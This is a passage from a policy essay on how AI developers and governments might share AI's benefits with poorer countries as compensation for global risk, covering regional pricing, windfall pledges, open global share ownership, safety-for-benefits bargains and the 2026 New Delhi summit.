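Access to AI is the easiest benefit to share because developers want customers anyway. They can charge less in poorer countries, as streaming and software companies already do. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues estimate that this price, $240 a year, is at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. That August, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Regional pricing has limits, since customers in rich countries can pretend to be elsewhere, and a company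 that already loses money on its users may not want to lose more.

Governments can also fund shared benefits, as donors do for vaccines, but the amounts have been tiny. A partnership that the United States announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, or about 1.5 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the American export bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing for foreign buyers of American AI. This financing was not a gift, and it served the supplier's interests as well as the buyer's.

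Computing power gives a country more independence than a subscription to AI services does, but chips are of little use without engineers, data and electricity. Diverting many chips from the leading developers would also slow frontier progress. Dennis and colleagues list this as a drawback, because recipients might lose more from delayed discoveries than they gained from the chips. But if those developers are already moving too fast for the world's good, slower progress would be a further benefit.

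Low-cost access to existing models can do a lot of good, and people benefit from it before they face the risks of the next frontier system. But if a country would keep that access anyway, the next system brings it no added benefit until developers have built it, and some of the danger comes from building it. Sharing the most capable models also spreads the means to do harm, so offering them as compensation can increase the risk they are meant to offset.

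Access programmes also leave a country dependent on its supplier. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful government could threaten to withdraw a service to get its way on unrelated matters.

### A windfall pledge

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a noticeable fraction of world output. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing and immediately improves its reputation. A trust or an international body could distribute the money.

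Suppose, as an invented example, that the threshold is 1 percent of world output, or $1.18 trillion a year, and that the company owes 20 percent of anything above it. A company that earned $2 trillion would pay about $164 billion, or $20 for every person on Earth. At that rate, it would take about six years to pay foreigners the $970 billion that would compensate them for a one-in-10,000 risk of death. For a larger risk, the pledge would have to be far more generous.

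The money also arrives only after the company has built and sold the technology. By then everyone has already run much of the risk, and if things have gone badly, nobody gets anything. Recipients can still gain in expectation if the payment is large enough, but they have to trust the company to pay.

OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt promises to share future AI profits. The company originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of them. Those shares could become very valuable, and the nonprofit did not have to wait for a windfall to own them. But the company and its investors changed the terms before the nonprofit had received any money under the cap, and the people who might have benefited had no vote. No particular creditor can sue to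 enforce a promise to humanity in general, so a contract with a named trust, signed before the profits exist, would be stronger.

Governments have easier ways to raise money. They could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or set up a global fund that bought shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. But voters at home can always reverse an aid budget. Wealthy countries have long had a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

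### Owning a share of the companies

Foreigners could instead own part of the companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private corporations develop artificial general intelligence under government regulation, with shares open to buyers worldwide. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Placing data centres in several countries would give foreign governments assets to seize if the host broke these promises.

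This approach is attractive because it relies on property law, which courts have applied for centuries, instead of a new institution. It is also close to the current system, since anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Google's parent company. Bostrom argues that it would be less unequal than a project run by the American government for Americans. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project would score 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

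That comparison sets a low standard. A person in Malawi with no savings owns nothing under either arrangement. A government, charity or religious organisation could buy shares for such people, but the poorest governments have the least money to invest.

Someone who pays $100 for a share worth $100 also receives no compensation for bearing the risk. The share is more like insurance, because a country that expects to lose its call centres to AI could use the profits of AI companies to make up part of the loss. Shares would compensate people only if somebody gave them away or sold them below their value. Bostrom hopes that organisations with a mission to benefit humanity will hold a significant part of the company, which comes closer to compensation.

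Foreign ownership raises the offset at the margin, because foreign shareholders receive part of the extra profit from each further step. In the earlier example, Americans owned the entire monopoly and the offset was 10 percent. If foreigners owned half of it, the offset would be 44 percent. Most of that gain would go to people who already had money to invest, so total compensation would improve much more than actual compensation.

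Shareholders also get votes, unlike people who receive aid. But they have a financial interest in faster AI development, and they may vote for risks that fall mainly on people who own no shares. Owning part of a company also does not guarantee access to its products. Bostrom expects that the host government may restrict foreign sales of the most capable systems for military reasons.

### Benefits in return for safety

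Producer governments might share more if they got something back. Dennis and colleagues describe a possible bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered peaceful nuclear technology along with limits on weapons. Countries that accepted common AI safety rules would get money or access to models. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), written at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly combines redistribution of economic gains and transfer of technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

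A bargain like this could both lower exported risk and raise benefits abroad. It could also make a race less intense, as sharing the prize does in Tan's model. But sharing technology, unlike sharing money, might help a rival catch up, and a country that gained a chance of winning could join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power for a similar reason.

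Attaching conditions to the benefits is in tension with the fair-share argument, though. A country that rejects the terms gets nothing, yet it faces the same global risk as one that accepts them. If the benefits are meant to compensate for risk, its people should receive them whatever their government signs. A producer could serve both aims by giving everyone a basic share without conditions and offering more to countries that join a safety agreement.

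### What governments have agreed

About 118 countries attended the AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. Bhavsar (2026) reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that the United States and China both signed, so the two main AI producers have publicly supported wider access.

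The part of the summit's outcome closest to benefit-sharing is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for affordable access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. The signatories only took note of it, according to India's public broadcaster, News On AIR (2026). The General Assembly likewise only took note of the articles on transboundary harm. The summit also set up a platform for copying successful AI projects between countries and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. These could help a health ministry find out which screening software has worked elsewhere, but they do not oblige any producer to pay for that software. Nobody at the summit put a price on the risk that recipients bear.

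The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes a workshop where experts proposed public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system, that would offer datasets and models as shared services. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors start immediately with digital infrastructure and with AI tools for health, education and farming, which add little risk, while governments negotiate over the rest.

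This kind of spending avoids both problems with a windfall pledge. A power line or disease laboratory built in 2027 helps people before developers take the risks of 2030, and a donor that later changes its mind cannot easily take either one back. The power line would also let people use future AI systems sooner, and the laboratory would help protect them from an engineered disease.
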